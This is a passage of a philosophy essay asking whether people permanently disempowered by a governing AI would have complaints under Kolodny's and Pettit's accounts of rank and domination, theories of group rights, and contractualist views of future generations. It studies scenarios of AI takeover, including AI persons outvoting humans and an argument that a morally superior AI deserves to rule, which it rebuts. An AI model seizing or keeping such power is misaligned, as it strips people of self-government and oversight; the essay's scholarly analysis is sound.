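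- He gets more respect, courtesy and willingness to help than she does, without having earned it.

These inequalities are often harmless, as when teachers give students orders or flight attendants tell passengers to sit down. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) describes what Kolodny calls tempering factors, which make a hierarchy less objectionable. The hierarchy may be brief, confined to one setting, limited in what the stronger party can demand, or easy to leave. *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority* (Alexandratos, 2025) adds two more factors from Kolodny's list. A higher authority may regulate the relationship, as the law regulates schools, and the two people may be equals elsewhere, for example as voters.

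A state lasts, reaches nearly everywhere and is hard for its citizens to escape, so Kolodny looks for other conditions. Officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, have no more discretion than those reasons justify, live under their own rules and answer to citizens. Citizens should all have an equal opportunity to influence officials.

But Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can stand in relations of inferiority. He asks what it would mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. On this view, the state raises a problem of rank only because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people" (quoted in Sharp 2023, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*). If software replaced those people, it is unclear whom citizens would rank below.

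### An AI that is not a person

Suppose the governing AI has no experiences and no moral status. On Kolodny's account, the bus driver then doesn't rank below it, just as she doesn't rank below the weather. If a storm floods her flat, she may have a strong complaint against the council for neglecting the drains, but it would be odd for her to feel inferior to the rain.

An AI could have authority in Kolodny's sense, because people could generally obey it, but he also requires somebody to occupy the higher rank. He says corporate bodies and forces of nature cannot occupy it because they belong to an entirely different moral category from people. That reason applies equally well to a machine without moral status, even though an AI differs from the weather in ways that seem to matter, since it can give orders, hear appeals and decide which street gets the new clinic.

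She might still feel inferior. Kolodny traces our dislike of low rank to the pecking orders of other social animals, and a machine that talks fluently and whose judgment is always better than hers could provoke the same reaction even if it is not a person. She could complain to the people who built it that they had made her life less pleasant, but that would not be a complaint about anyone ranking above her.

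### An AI with the same moral status as people

If the AI is a person whose interests matter as much as a human's, Kolodny's reason for excluding it disappears. It still isn't a natural person, but being made of silicon doesn't seem to excuse it from a complaint that people could make against a king. Its rule would be permanent and inescapable and would cover most of life, so hardly anything would temper it. If many AI persons governed together, people might rank below each of them. Kolodny similarly says that a slave owned collectively by a family may be inferior to each member.

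A scrupulous AI could meet some of Kolodny's conditions for officials by acting only for impersonal reasons and obeying its own rules. It would not answer to citizens or give them equal influence, but Kolodny leaves open whether a state needs equal influence to avoid subordinating people. Sharp calls this a striking departure from Kolodny's earlier work. If equal influence is optional, the AI or a sufficiently conscientious monarch might not count as anyone's superior. I think many relational egalitarians would take this as a reason to require equal influence.

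If AIs were persons with equal status, they could object to ranking below humans just as humans could object to ranking below them, so people could not demand to stay above AIs. The obvious arrangement would be to share power equally, but this might not help people much.

Suppose that eight billion humans vote alongside eighty billion AI persons. Pettit reports Kolodny's formal test, under which two voters have equal influence if their votes have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. By this test, a human bus driver has as much influence as any AI, since their votes count equally. But if the AI persons usually agree with one another, humans will lose whenever they disagree with them. Kolodny admits that the assumption about voting patterns is unrealistic. He also wants people to have equal opportunities to persuade each other, but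 this would help only if the AI persons were open to persuasion. Humans could therefore be permanently disempowered even if each of them had as much formal influence as any AI.

### An AI that matters more than people

Most philosophers think that nothing matters more morally than a human being. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a future being might matter more.

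An AI might rank above us because it has far more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as the capacity for pleasure, reasoning, friendship or creative work. But Schwitzgebel points out that we don't think people who feel more joy and suffering, or who reason better, deserve more consideration than others. This suggests that everyone above some threshold has full and equal status, so an AI far above it would still be our equal. To rank above us, the AI might need so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from us in kind. Or its interests might carry more weight in practice despite its equal status, as some utilitarians put humans before mice because humans have richer experiences.

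A being might instead have some morally important capacity that we lack and cannot imagine, much as a sea turtle cannot imagine cryptocurrency. The threshold helps less here, because it concerns capacities that humans already have. Schwitzgebel points out that if moral standing has several sources, we have no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them.

His remaining route depends on how we count AIs. If an AI can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, there may be no fact about whether it should count as one person or a hundred, and for some purposes it might deserve more weight than one human. This would make the vote above even harder to arrange fairly, because nobody could say how many AI voters there were.

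If an AI did matter more than people, its defenders might say that it deserved to rank above them. Kolodny's account gives them some support, because he objects only to regard that someone has not merited. People might owe such an AI more consideration, and they could not call it a slight when it received more. But how much a being matters does not settle whether it should rule. A newborn baby has full moral status but is not fit to govern anyone, and even a brilliant surgeon has no right to run her patients' lives. Colonial governments also justified their rule by claiming that the peoples they governed were inferior, which is a reason for suspicion when the stronger party makes this argument.

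### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

The bus driver's complaint about rank therefore depends on what kind of thing the AI is, which people might never find out, whereas her complaint about domination does not. In his 2026 paper, Pettit agrees with Kolodny that nobody can rank below a collective body, but points out that a collective body can still dominate people if it is an agent with enough unchecked power over them.

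Pettit also argues that people can be dominated without noticing it, but can't be subordinate, as Kolodny describes it, without noticing. The difference in power has to register with them, as when the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker party submits by fearing it or being grateful that it goes unused. Someone who discovers years later that another person had secret power over her was dominated all along, but was not subordinate at the time.

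If people lose power gradually while elections go on as before, citizens who have not noticed would not be subordinate, even if the AI were a person. They would still be dominated, and could rightly say so when they found out.

Pettit also concludes, less convincingly, that either party can end subordination by changing its attitude. Torvald could end Nora's by having only goodwill towards her, and Nora could end it by being defiant, so she would be partly to blame if she remained subordinate. But on Pettit's own summary of Kolodny, it is enough for subordination that the stronger party uses its power and the weaker party notices. Defiance would therefore not help Nora while Torvald kept giving her orders, nor would it help people whose taxes an AI was setting.

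Pettit's account still fits AI better, because it covers all three possibilities about moral status and does not depend on what people notice. Its weakness is that the complaint may weigh less against AI than the usual examples of domination, such as the kindly master and the benevolent despot, lead us to think. MacRae suggests in *Does domination require unequal power?* that inferior status is central to what unites those examples. If so, some of our horror at them comes from the thought of one human being lording it over another, and we can't assume that as much horror is appropriate when the ruler is a machine with no moral status.

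### When a few people rule through AI

Kolodny's condition is met if the AI obeys a small group of people. He holds that if one body controls how another uses its power, those subject to that power are subordinate to the body in control. An AI that runs the police and the tax office for twelve people therefore places everyone else beneath those twelve, just as human officials would. The twelve would have power over everyone else, more influence over third parties than anyone else has, and probably a great deal of unearned deference. If their rule were permanent, little would temper it.

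Milder versions of ranking below AI already exist. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ride-hailing and food delivery apps set the pay for each task, workers cannot contest it, and the companies can control when people work by changing prices. The institute concludes that the algorithm perpetuates an existing inequality of power between bosses and workers. A driver who resents the app can reasonably direct the complaint at the company.

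By the same reasoning, people can complain about how an AI comes to power, even if nobody controls it afterwards. If the leaders of one company knowingly release a system that will permanently govern everyone, they exercise enormous power over billions of people who had no say. This inequality of power might last only an afternoon, but it would determine the rest of those people's lives. Kolodny treats brief inequalities of power as less objectionable, which is plausible for brief encounters without such lasting effects. Everyone else could object that a few people, no better than they are, decided how they would be governed.

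This is a serious complaint, but Kolodny's cases do not show how serious. To isolate inferiority, he has to remove every other harm, which leaves cases with small stakes, such as the two hours of overtime. Slavery and caste have enormous stakes, but they involve too many other wrongs to show how bad inferiority is by itself. Neither kind of case gives much reason to think that low rank alone is nearly as bad for a person as being killed. Someone living comfortably under the rule of a few would have a stronger complaint than one about unfair overtime, since it would concern her whole life, but its strength could still fall anywhere in a very wide range.

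### Whether it helps that everyone is in the same position

If an AI without moral status ruled everybody, people might be more equal with each other than ever before. A former prime minister would have no more influence than a bus driver. Employers could not bully their workers, and billionaires could not buy laws. A relational egalitarian who cared only about rank among people might have to count this as progress.

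Kolodny comes close to accepting this. Alexandratos had argued that an unequal relationship is oppressive when the weaker party cannot influence its terms. In his 2025 reply, Kolodny considers people who are all equally unable to influence the social framework they live in. He thinks there is a complaint against inferiority if that framework gives some of them more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. If it treats them all alike, his account seems to give them no such complaint.

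Sharp raises the opposite worry, that choosing your next master together with a million fellow slaves does little to temper your servitude. He thinks Kolodny can answer this, because equal influence is only one of several conditions that a government must meet. But each slave in the example has a complaint against the master, and sharing it with the others does not weaken it. Equality among the people at the bottom therefore removes the complaint about rank only if no person ranks above them, including those who built the AI or profit from it.

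On Pettit's account, people can be dominated even if they are all equally disempowered. He wants citizens' security to be adequate as well as equal, and if an AI could interfere with everyone at will, their security would be equal but inadequate. Icardi makes a related objection to Kolodny, using Dorothea Gädeke's idea that a system of norms can disempower people without any identifiable superior. Kolodny replies that such a system leaves some people with less power than others, which his account already covers. This reply works for sexism, where men gain relative to women, but not for an AI-run economy that leaves everyone equally powerless.

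Valliere argues in *Hierarchy and Anarchy* that people can have a collective claim against large structural hierarchies, which might fill this gap. But Kolodny insists that any objection to a social structure must be one that some individual has on his or her own behalf, and a contractualist would agree. Wilson offers a more personal basis for complaint. He thinks people may have claims to good civic relationships with one another, as well as claims against being put beneath someone. Under the AI, the bus driver could still be on equal terms with her neighbours, but they would no longer settle things together as fellow citizens, and she might miss that even if nobody ranked above her.

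## Does humanity's loss of self-government come down to complaints of single persons?

An AI might leave the retired bus driver free in her private life, and not outrank her or anyone else, yet still run taxes, energy and everything else that people used to decide together. She would then have lost something she only ever had jointly with others. This is awkward for a claims-based view such as Scanlon's, which can count humanity's loss of self-government only as far as it is bad for each person considered separately.

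### Rights that people hold together

Raz worked out how people could have a right together that none of them has alone. On his general account, someone has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put other people under a duty. Peter Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, quotes the three conditions that Raz sets for a collective right. In plainer words, they are:

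- Some interest of human beings justifies putting someone under a duty.
- People have this interest as members of a group. It is an interest in a public good, and they have a right to the good because it serves them as members.
- No single member's interest in the good is enough by itself to justify the duty.

A public good is open to every member of a group, and one member's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Jones gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. Every pedestrian has an interest in a network of safe walkways, but one pedestrian's interest is not enough to require the city to build it. The interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough, in which case they have a right to the walkways as a group.

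Self-government seems to fit this pattern. No single person can demand that a whole country govern itself just because she would like it to. Jones also points out that a people's right to run its common affairs can't be the sum of its members' rights to run their own lives, because those rights don't extend to other people's lives.

If the right to self-government rests on many interests that are each too weak to justify it alone, someone who refuses to add up claims can't give it much weight. Raz doesn't face this problem, because he thinks the size of a group affects both whether it has a right and how strong the right is. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda doubts that sharing an interest makes it more important. When the members of an orchestra play different parts, they create something new, but people with a shared interest are more like an orchestra playing a single note,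 which only gets louder. So the right's extra strength has to come from adding up interests, which a strict contractualist refuses to do.

However, Raz's last condition implies only that each person's interest is too weak to justify a particular duty, not that the interest is trivial. Some duties are more burdensome than others. The lone pedestrian may be in real danger every morning, but walkways across a whole city are expensive. If they cost almost nothing, her interest alone might be enough to justify building them. The duty not to build an AI that nobody could ever remove from power might likewise be light or very burdensome. We therefore need some other way of judging how much self-government matters to one person.

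### What one vote is worth

One obvious measure is a voter's chance of changing the result. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated this chance from polls taken a week before the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that a candidate would need that state to win by the probability that its vote would then be tied. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) gave chances ranging from about 1 in a million to practically nothing in states such as Wyoming and Oklahoma.

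Suppose, generously, that victory for the better candidate is worth as much to a voter as an extra year of healthy life. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a 1 in 60 million chance of that benefit is worth about half a second. Over fifteen elections in a lifetime, the total is about eight seconds. If this is all that a person loses with self-government, her complaint is far weaker than a complaint against being killed.

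Her share in a government of all humanity would be smaller still. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports Toby Ord's proof of a rough minimum for a voter's chance of being decisive in any election decided by a single overall count. Let *n* be the number of voters and *u* the underdog's chance of winning. The underdog wins in about *n*/2 of the possible counts, so the average probability of each of these counts is about 2*u*/*n*. Ord assumes that the probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as the average count in which the underdog wins, so a voter's chance of being decisive is at least about 2*u*/*n*.

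If five billion adults voted and the underdog had a one in four chance of winning, this minimum would be 1 in 10 billion. A vote would then be worth about three thousandths of a second of healthy life. If the true chance were ten times the minimum, a vote would still be worth only a thirtieth of a second.

Ord concludes from his proof that voting can still do a lot of good on average. The chance of being decisive shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit from a better government grows at the same rate. This is a sensible reason to vote, but it doesn't strengthen the bus driver's complaint, because it depends on adding together benefits to millions of other people.

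But the bus driver's chance of being decisive measures what she contributes to self-government, which may be very different from what she gets out of it. Jones mentions an industrialist who badly pollutes a town's air. Clean air is a public good, yet we can reasonably say that he violates each resident's right, and the harm to one resident's lungs is no smaller because the town has many residents. Similarly, if someone breaks up a party of twenty people, each guest loses the whole party. If living in a self-governing society is good for the bus driver, she loses all of that good rather than an eight-billionth of it.

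### What a person gets from self-government

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, look for the benefit in belonging to what they call encompassing groups, such as nations, tribes and some religious communities. These groups have a culture that covers many sides of life and shapes the tastes and options of people who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members, they and others treat membership as an important fact about who they are, and belonging doesn't depend on achievement. The groups are also too large for everyone to know everyone else. Tottenham Hotspur supporters and fiction readers are not encompassing groups.

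People's goals and relationships depend heavily on such groups, and their self-respect suffers when others despise the group. Margalit and Raz conclude that members' interests in the group's prosperity and self-respect are "among the most vital human interests". Each member personally has this interest, and it is worth far more than eight seconds of life.

But this interest is in the group's doing well, and Margalit and Raz treat self-government mainly as a means to that. Groups without a state often suffer persecution, contempt or neglect, so it is reasonable to let them decide whether to have one. Margalit and Raz reject the argument that a group needs its own government for its members to express who they are. In normal times, they say, people can take or leave politics, and someone who wants to be involved in something larger can join a social club. They even think an impartial tribunal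 with the power to enforce its rulings would be much better than the groups themselves at deciding which of them should be independent, but no such tribunal exists.

A benevolent AI might be that tribunal. It could pay for Welsh schools, protect sacred sites and stop one nation from bullying another more reliably than any government has. Margalit and Raz would still count it as a loss that politics was no longer an option. They also think it matters whether people feel at home or humiliated, even if the feeling is mistaken, so people who felt humiliated by AI rule would have a further complaint, while those whose culture was thriving and who felt perfectly at home would have much less to complain about.

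Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, thinks that people have another interest in self-government. She compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave:

- The instrumentalist explanation is that they governed unjustly.
- The democratic explanation is that they gave their subjects no vote.
- The associative explanation, which she defends, is that their subjects could not affirm the institutions they lived under as a shared project of their own.

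Stilz objects that the instrumentalist explanation would allow a reformed empire that protected everyone's basic rights. The explanation treats people only as "takers" of institutions, who benefit or suffer from them, but people also want to be "makers" of institutions.

To challenge the democratic explanation, Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Qaddafi, annexed Libya and made every Libyan a full French citizen. A Libyan would then vote alongside 72 million others, rather than the 6 million in an independent democracy. Either way, she would have a vote with minuscule influence. Stilz thinks the Libyan would still have an objection to the annexation. If so, the objection cannot be about the size of her share of control.

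Stilz's own view is that citizens jointly keep a state going by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with its officials. Those who value doing this together can see the state as partly their work. If Argentina annexed Brazil and ran it equally well, a tourist there would have no reason to mind, but a Brazilian might mind a great deal. Stilz also says she would feel disrespected if her dean overruled a hiring decision she and her colleagues had made, even if the dean imposed the candidate she had wanted.

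One person can make this complaint, and AI rule would provoke it even if the AI were popular. Once the state no longer needed people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the bus driver could still obey the law and wish the system well, but it would run just as smoothly if nobody did, so people would only receive from the system and contribute nothing to it.

How much this matters to Stilz is less clear. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his relationship with his state to one with a life insurance company. Stilz believes that most people are not like this and would protest if a just foreign power annexed their country, but she grants that this is an empirical question and that the objection to annexation would be much weaker if she were wrong. She thinks that a group that is well treated and has the vote but remains alienated from its state has a claim that can justify imposing at least moderate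 burdens on others. People under AI would have lost more than that group, since their votes would decide nothing. But people think the claim not to be killed can justify far more than moderate burdens. Stilz also relies on the same kind of sum as Raz when she argues that new borders may be justified for the sake of peace and stability, since she says that one person's interest is not enough but a large group's aggregate interest often is.

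In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, Miller criticises theories, including Stilz's and Jeremy Waldron's, that start from Immanuel Kant's account of the state and try to avoid any appeal to nationality. He doubts Stilz's view that political cooperation alone can explain which groups have a claim to their own state. If people can claim a new state whenever they stop affirming the old one, any region with a grievance can leave, which contradicts Kant's idea that we must submit to a just state whether we like it or not. If they can't, something else must explain which groups have a claim. Miller thinks it is a shared identity, usually made up of language, history and customs as well as political values. Ireland had 105 of the 707 seats at Westminster in 1918, but the Irish still did not feel that British laws were theirs.

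### Whether humanity has ever governed itself

If Miller is right, a person can co-author her own nation's laws, but it is doubtful that she co-authors anything with the whole of humanity. No government has ever represented everyone. McMahan (1996) argues in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that self-determination is an ideal only for groups with the right kind of unity. Self-government would have no point for all left-handed people, or for the Swedes and the Japanese as a single body. Members must share something important, such as a culture or a commitment to certain political principles, and they must also want to make a common life. Americans and Australians are both committed to democracy, but it does not follow that they should govern themselves jointly.

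Humanity meets these standards poorly. It has no common language or way of life, and most people have never wanted to share a government with everyone else. Miller notes that Kant rejected a world state, partly because he expected it to become a despotism that would end in "the graveyard of freedom". Miller also notes that Kant thought nature uses language and religion to keep peoples apart.

McMahan says a group's self-determination can mean having its own state, controlling its own essential affairs, or letting all its members take part in governing. He thinks control of its own affairs is the core. Humanity has never had a state or a common vote, but it has at least had no outside ruler, and some people may value that for its own sake. McMahan quotes a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians* who might fight for the Haitian dictator Papa Doc if American marines invaded, since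 "At least he's Haitian". Someone might similarly prefer a human dictator to an AI ruler because the dictator is human.

But not everyone shares this attitude. McMahan also cites Christopher Morris's point that until the twentieth century most peoples, including Europeans, lived under foreign rulers, and that most seem to have preferred foreigners who ruled justly to unjust rulers of their own. This makes it hard to be confident that every person has a strong interest in having human rulers, regardless of how well they rule.

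It seems more accurate to say that people would lose the self-government of their own countries, in every country at once. Someone in a well-run democracy would lose most. On McMahan's account, someone whose state serves only a ruling clique is not part of a self-determining people, so she would mainly lose the prospect of becoming part of one. That prospect has value because, as Miller remarks, if self-determination were valuable only where it already exists, nobody would have a reason to start it. By the same reasoning, people would also lose something if they could never build a government for the whole world, even though they have not built one yet.

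AI rule might also create some of the unity that humanity lacks. Being human rarely distinguishes one person from another today, but in a world full of AI systems it could become one of the first things people notice about someone, and they might begin to feel that they share a predicament. Stilz allows that an organised liberation movement can be the kind of political relationship that gives a group a claim to govern itself. Such a movement could have a good claim even if permanent disempowerment meant it had no hope of success.

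### If the claim belongs to the group itself

A critic could reply that it is a mistake to look for a benefit to the bus driver, because a people can have a claim of its own. Jones distinguishes two conceptions of group rights. On the collective conception, which is Raz's, the members hold a right jointly, while on the corporate conception the group holds it as a single entity. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, defends the corporate conception of peoples and objects that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism almost as a religious principle that nobody may question.

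Preda gives this side some support, although she doesn't claim that the corporate conception is true. She argues that anyone who starts from shared individual interests ends up with either a bundle of individual rights or a group that has interests of its own. A right that people held jointly would depend on every one of them. The cyclists' right to a cycle path would then disappear if one cyclist moved away, and a newcomer would have no part in it, which is absurd.

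Preda and Jones also agree that members of a group cannot jointly hold a right against one of themselves, because that member would then have a right against himself. This is a problem for the idea that humanity has a right against the people who build a disempowering AI, since the builders are human. Either humanity is an entity separate from its members, or the right belongs to everybody except the builders, in which case it begins to look like many individual complaints.

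Treating humanity as a separate claimant would break the rule that only single persons have complaints. It would also allow the group's interests to differ from those of its members. Jones describes a university that aims at excellence but has no excellent staff, so it is in the university's interest to dismiss them all. Similarly, humanity's interest in a long and glorious future might conflict with the interests of everyone now alive.

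It is also unclear how to weigh a group's claim to govern itself against one person's claim not to be killed. If the group's claim grows stronger with the number of human beings, it is hard to distinguish from the forbidden sum of individual complaints. Margalit and Raz accept something like this. They hold that a group's interest matters because of its value to individuals, so other things being equal, "numbers matter". If the claim doesn't depend on numbers, we would need some other reason to think it strong, and that reason can't be the group's own suffering, because a group has no experiences of its own. Pettit took a more individualist line in *Republicanism*. He thought that a powerful agent may aim its domination at a group, but that it always ends up dominating individual people, in some collective identity or capacity. On his view, we have to look for the harm of collective domination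 in what it does to the members.

### A loss that wrongs nobody

Alternatively, the end of human self-government might be terrible without giving anyone a complaint. Scanlon thinks that other things matter besides what people owe to each other. Someone who cuts down an ancient forest for fun may be doing something bad even if no one ever wanted to visit it. Margalit and Raz think that the prosperity of encompassing groups is valuable in itself, so they decline to call themselves moral individualists. One could also hold that a humanity that runs its own affairs is valuable in itself.

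This may well be true, and it would give AI developers a reason to stop. But the reason would have no special connection with the bus driver, since a visitor from another planet could give it just as well. Reasons of this sort also seem weak when weighed against someone's life. The death of a language is a great loss, but few people would kill a bystander to prevent it. If the case against disempowerment rested only on the value of a self-governing humanity, it would be hard to show that preventing disempowerment could justify killing someone.

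### Having no standing to object

Suppose an official strikes one woman off the electoral register because he dislikes her face. She has a serious grievance, even though, by the earlier calculation, she loses only half a second of healthy life at the next election. Jones points out that the right to vote belongs to each citizen individually, unlike a people's right to govern itself, so the official has wronged her and not only the electorate.

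Stilz groups several explanations of this grievance together as the public equality argument. Waldron thinks each person's own view of what is just deserves consideration. Charles Beitz stresses each person's interest in being publicly recognized as an equal citizen. Thomas Christiano argues that justice must be seen to be done, and that people whose opinions count for nothing may reasonably suspect that their interests count for less. None of these explanations depends on how likely anyone is to decide an election.

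Stilz rejects the public equality argument as an account of decolonisation because it can't explain why Libyans with full French citizenship would still have an objection. The Libyan case is about which people should govern themselves together. Permanently disempowered people have no effective vote in any political body, large or small, so the argument applies to them even if Stilz is right about Libya.

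It applies less strongly here than to the woman on the register, though. Part of her grievance is that everyone else can still vote. If an AI struck everybody off the register, she could no longer complain that the official had singled her out, and if the AI were not a person, she could not complain that it had placed itself above her. She could still complain that no one had to take any notice of her view about how she should live with others.

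An AI that held all the power might still listen to people's objections and change its plans when someone made a good point. If having standing means getting a fair hearing, people could have it without any power, and the complaint that they had lost it would disappear. If it means that their objections must be able to force a change, people have standing only through control, and an ordinary person's share of control is tiny.

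But she does not need to force a change alone. Under a decent government, she can object in public, and the government has to give way if enough people come to agree with her. She contributes very little to this arrangement but benefits from it fully, as she does from clean air. Without this arrangement, she has Pettit's complaint about unchecked power, even against an AI that could not touch her basic liberties.

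The complaint is therefore personal, and it does not shrink as the population grows. But it hardly seems as serious as a complaint against being killed. Many people live for decades in countries where they cannot vote, and a good number chose to move there for work. They may resent having no say, but they do not usually think they have lost something comparable to their lives. They are better off than the bus driver in one respect, since they can often go home or apply for citizenship, while under permanent disempowerment she would have no way to regain a say.

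## Do living people have a complaint about the future left to their descendants?

Permanent disempowerment would last as long as there were people, so nearly everyone who lived under it would be born after it began. On a claims-based view, it is hard to rely on their complaints alone, because those complaints may be very weak, and some philosophers doubt that these people would have any.

### Why future people's own complaints look weak

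In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. This saves 50 lives in expectation, so someone who adds up welfare would fund the research. But the research gives each of the 100 million only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved, while the treatment is almost certain to save each patient. If we compare individuals' claims in pairs, any patient's claim is far stronger.

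Arthur might try to justify the research by its results, and say that it will save 50 people, whoever they turn out to be. Curran thinks Arthur could say this if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's. But the catastrophe will kill either the whole country or nobody, so the research cannot save exactly 50 people. Arthur can point only to 100 million complaints against death, each discounted almost to nothing.

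Limited aggregation doesn't justify the research either. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Harry ought to cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's likely death, then complaints about tiny risks are not relevant to a complaint about near-certain death, and no number of them can outweigh it.

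Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, thinks that people in the far future are usually in the position of the 100 million. The danger to them may be large, but nobody today can predictably do much about it, so any one measure barely changes each person's prospects. A government could reply that many small measures together would probably succeed. Curran accepts this kind of reply for earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans, which reliably save lives when disaster comes, but doubts that anyone could combine enough measures against catastrophes in the far future.

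This argument depends on how little control we have over the far future, and Curran exempts acts with reliable long-term effects, such as leaving money in trust. Releasing an AI that was certain to rule forever would be another such act. Future people would therefore have weak complaints against a government that skipped one modest safety measure, but possibly strong ones against a company that knowingly released such an AI. The weakness doesn't come from being unborn, since Arthur's 100 million are already alive and the bus driver's complaint about a small increase in risk would weaken in the same way.

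The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, concerns only people who don't yet exist. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and AI rule would change both almost everywhere. A woman born into comfortable disempowerment in 2150 would probably never have existed if the developers had stopped in time, because her great-grandparents would not have met. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that AI rule made her worse off.

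Curran sets this problem aside and assumes, citing Caspar Hare and Rahul Kumar, that future people can have ordinary complaints. One reason to agree is that a complaint need not be about being worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them to hand it over as a slave. The child might have a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, but most people think the couple wrong it. The woman born in 2150 could similarly object to living under a power she cannot check. Still, philosophers disagree about such cases, and her complaint, unlike those of people already alive, depends on how that dispute is resolved.

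### What people now alive want from the future

Living people might have a complaint of their own about what comes after them. Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives the best-known reason to think so. He uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler asks us to imagine knowing that we will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent. Part of the horror is that our families and friends would die early, so he adds a case from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which everyone alive can still expect a normal lifespan but nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. People in the novel sink into apathy, and even sex and music lose their appeal.

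Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them. He thinks this would happen even if robots looked after the last generation in its old age. By contrast, everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats that as a crisis. He concludes that, in this one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

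Scheffler admits that all this is speculation about how people would react. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios quite robustly. Scheffler himself thinks that people would still want relief from severe pain and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance. But if he is even partly right, a catastrophe after someone's death can make her life go worse while she is alive, which gives her a complaint on her own behalf.

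### Descendants who survive but direct nothing

People still have children in comfortable disempowerment, so the living keep most of what they would lose in Scheffler's cases, where humanity dies out. How much a living person loses depends on what she was trying to do.

Scheffler's main example is cancer research. The asteroid would undermine it because success may be a long way off and because most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Under a benevolent AI, the cure would probably come sooner and help patients for centuries. The researcher might find that nobody needed her, which could be bitter after twenty years of work. But a sufficiently capable AI would replace her even if voters could switch it off the next morning, so her complaint is about being replaced, not about humanity losing power.

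Art and scholarship depend on an audience, and they would still have one. A novelist could hope for readers in 2150, though she might worry that the AI would choose what they read.

Scheffler counts much activism, and many efforts to reform institutions, among the projects that an early end to humanity would threaten. Disempowerment would threaten some of them too. A campaigner who wants every child to have enough to eat might see the AI achieve that within a year. But a trade unionist who has spent thirty years winning workers a say in how their factories run would see her cause fail for good, and so would someone who helped write a constitution in the hope that later generations would improve it.

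Traditions divide in a similar way. Scheffler describes them as practices through which people preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime, and says that those who take part can think of themselves as custodians. A choir or a language could flourish under AI. A village that has run its own affairs by public meeting since the Middle Ages could keep the meeting, but only as a kind of re-enactment. (The end of a whole people's way of life, which conquest has sometimes brought about, would be a larger loss than this.)

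Scheffler also thinks people want a personal connection with the future. If people we love outlive us, he says, the world after our death seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party we had to leave early. The bus driver would keep this connection because her grandchildren would still be alive after her death, although they would no longer have a say in how the world is run.

It is less clear whether disempowerment would cause the general loss of heart that James describes. Scheffler believes that our sense of what matters depends on taking for granted that human life is a thriving, continuing enterprise. Human life would continue under the AI, and by many measures it would thrive. He also says that human survival matters to us even though people's values will change in ways we would not always welcome. This suggests that having descendants without power would be much better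 than having none. Most people in the past had no prospect of directing their societies, yet they still planted orchards and taught their children trades. But they could imagine that their great-grandchildren might have more say, and people under permanent disempowerment could not.

### What contractualism can say against extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons to think extinction wrong:

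- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only pain or death and psychological trauma as reasons against human extinction. People who are never born cannot object to anything, and the loss of civilisation is not, as such, a loss to any particular person. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, call Scanlon the most notable of the philosophers who would give merely possible people no weight, a view they reject.

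Very little on her list applies to comfortable disempowerment. Nobody dies or suffers physical pain, so the living could complain only of trauma, and many of them might be fairly happy.

Scheffler's work gives a reason to think the list is too short. He imagines a drug that would make people in a doomed world falsely believe that humanity had a future. It would relieve their distress, but he thinks they would not regard it as a real remedy, because they wanted humanity to go on. The trade unionist could similarly say that if her life's work can no longer succeed, she has lost something even if nobody tells her, and that a drug that cheered her up would not give it back. Her reason is personal, so a contractualist should be able to accept it along with trauma.

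Johann Frick defends a different reason to preserve humanity. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes him as locating this value in human capacities such as language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and art. He also says that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against giving humanity this extra value. Even if Frick is right, this value again gives nobody in particular a complaint. It is also a weak basis for objecting to comfortable disempowerment, because people would keep every capacity he lists.

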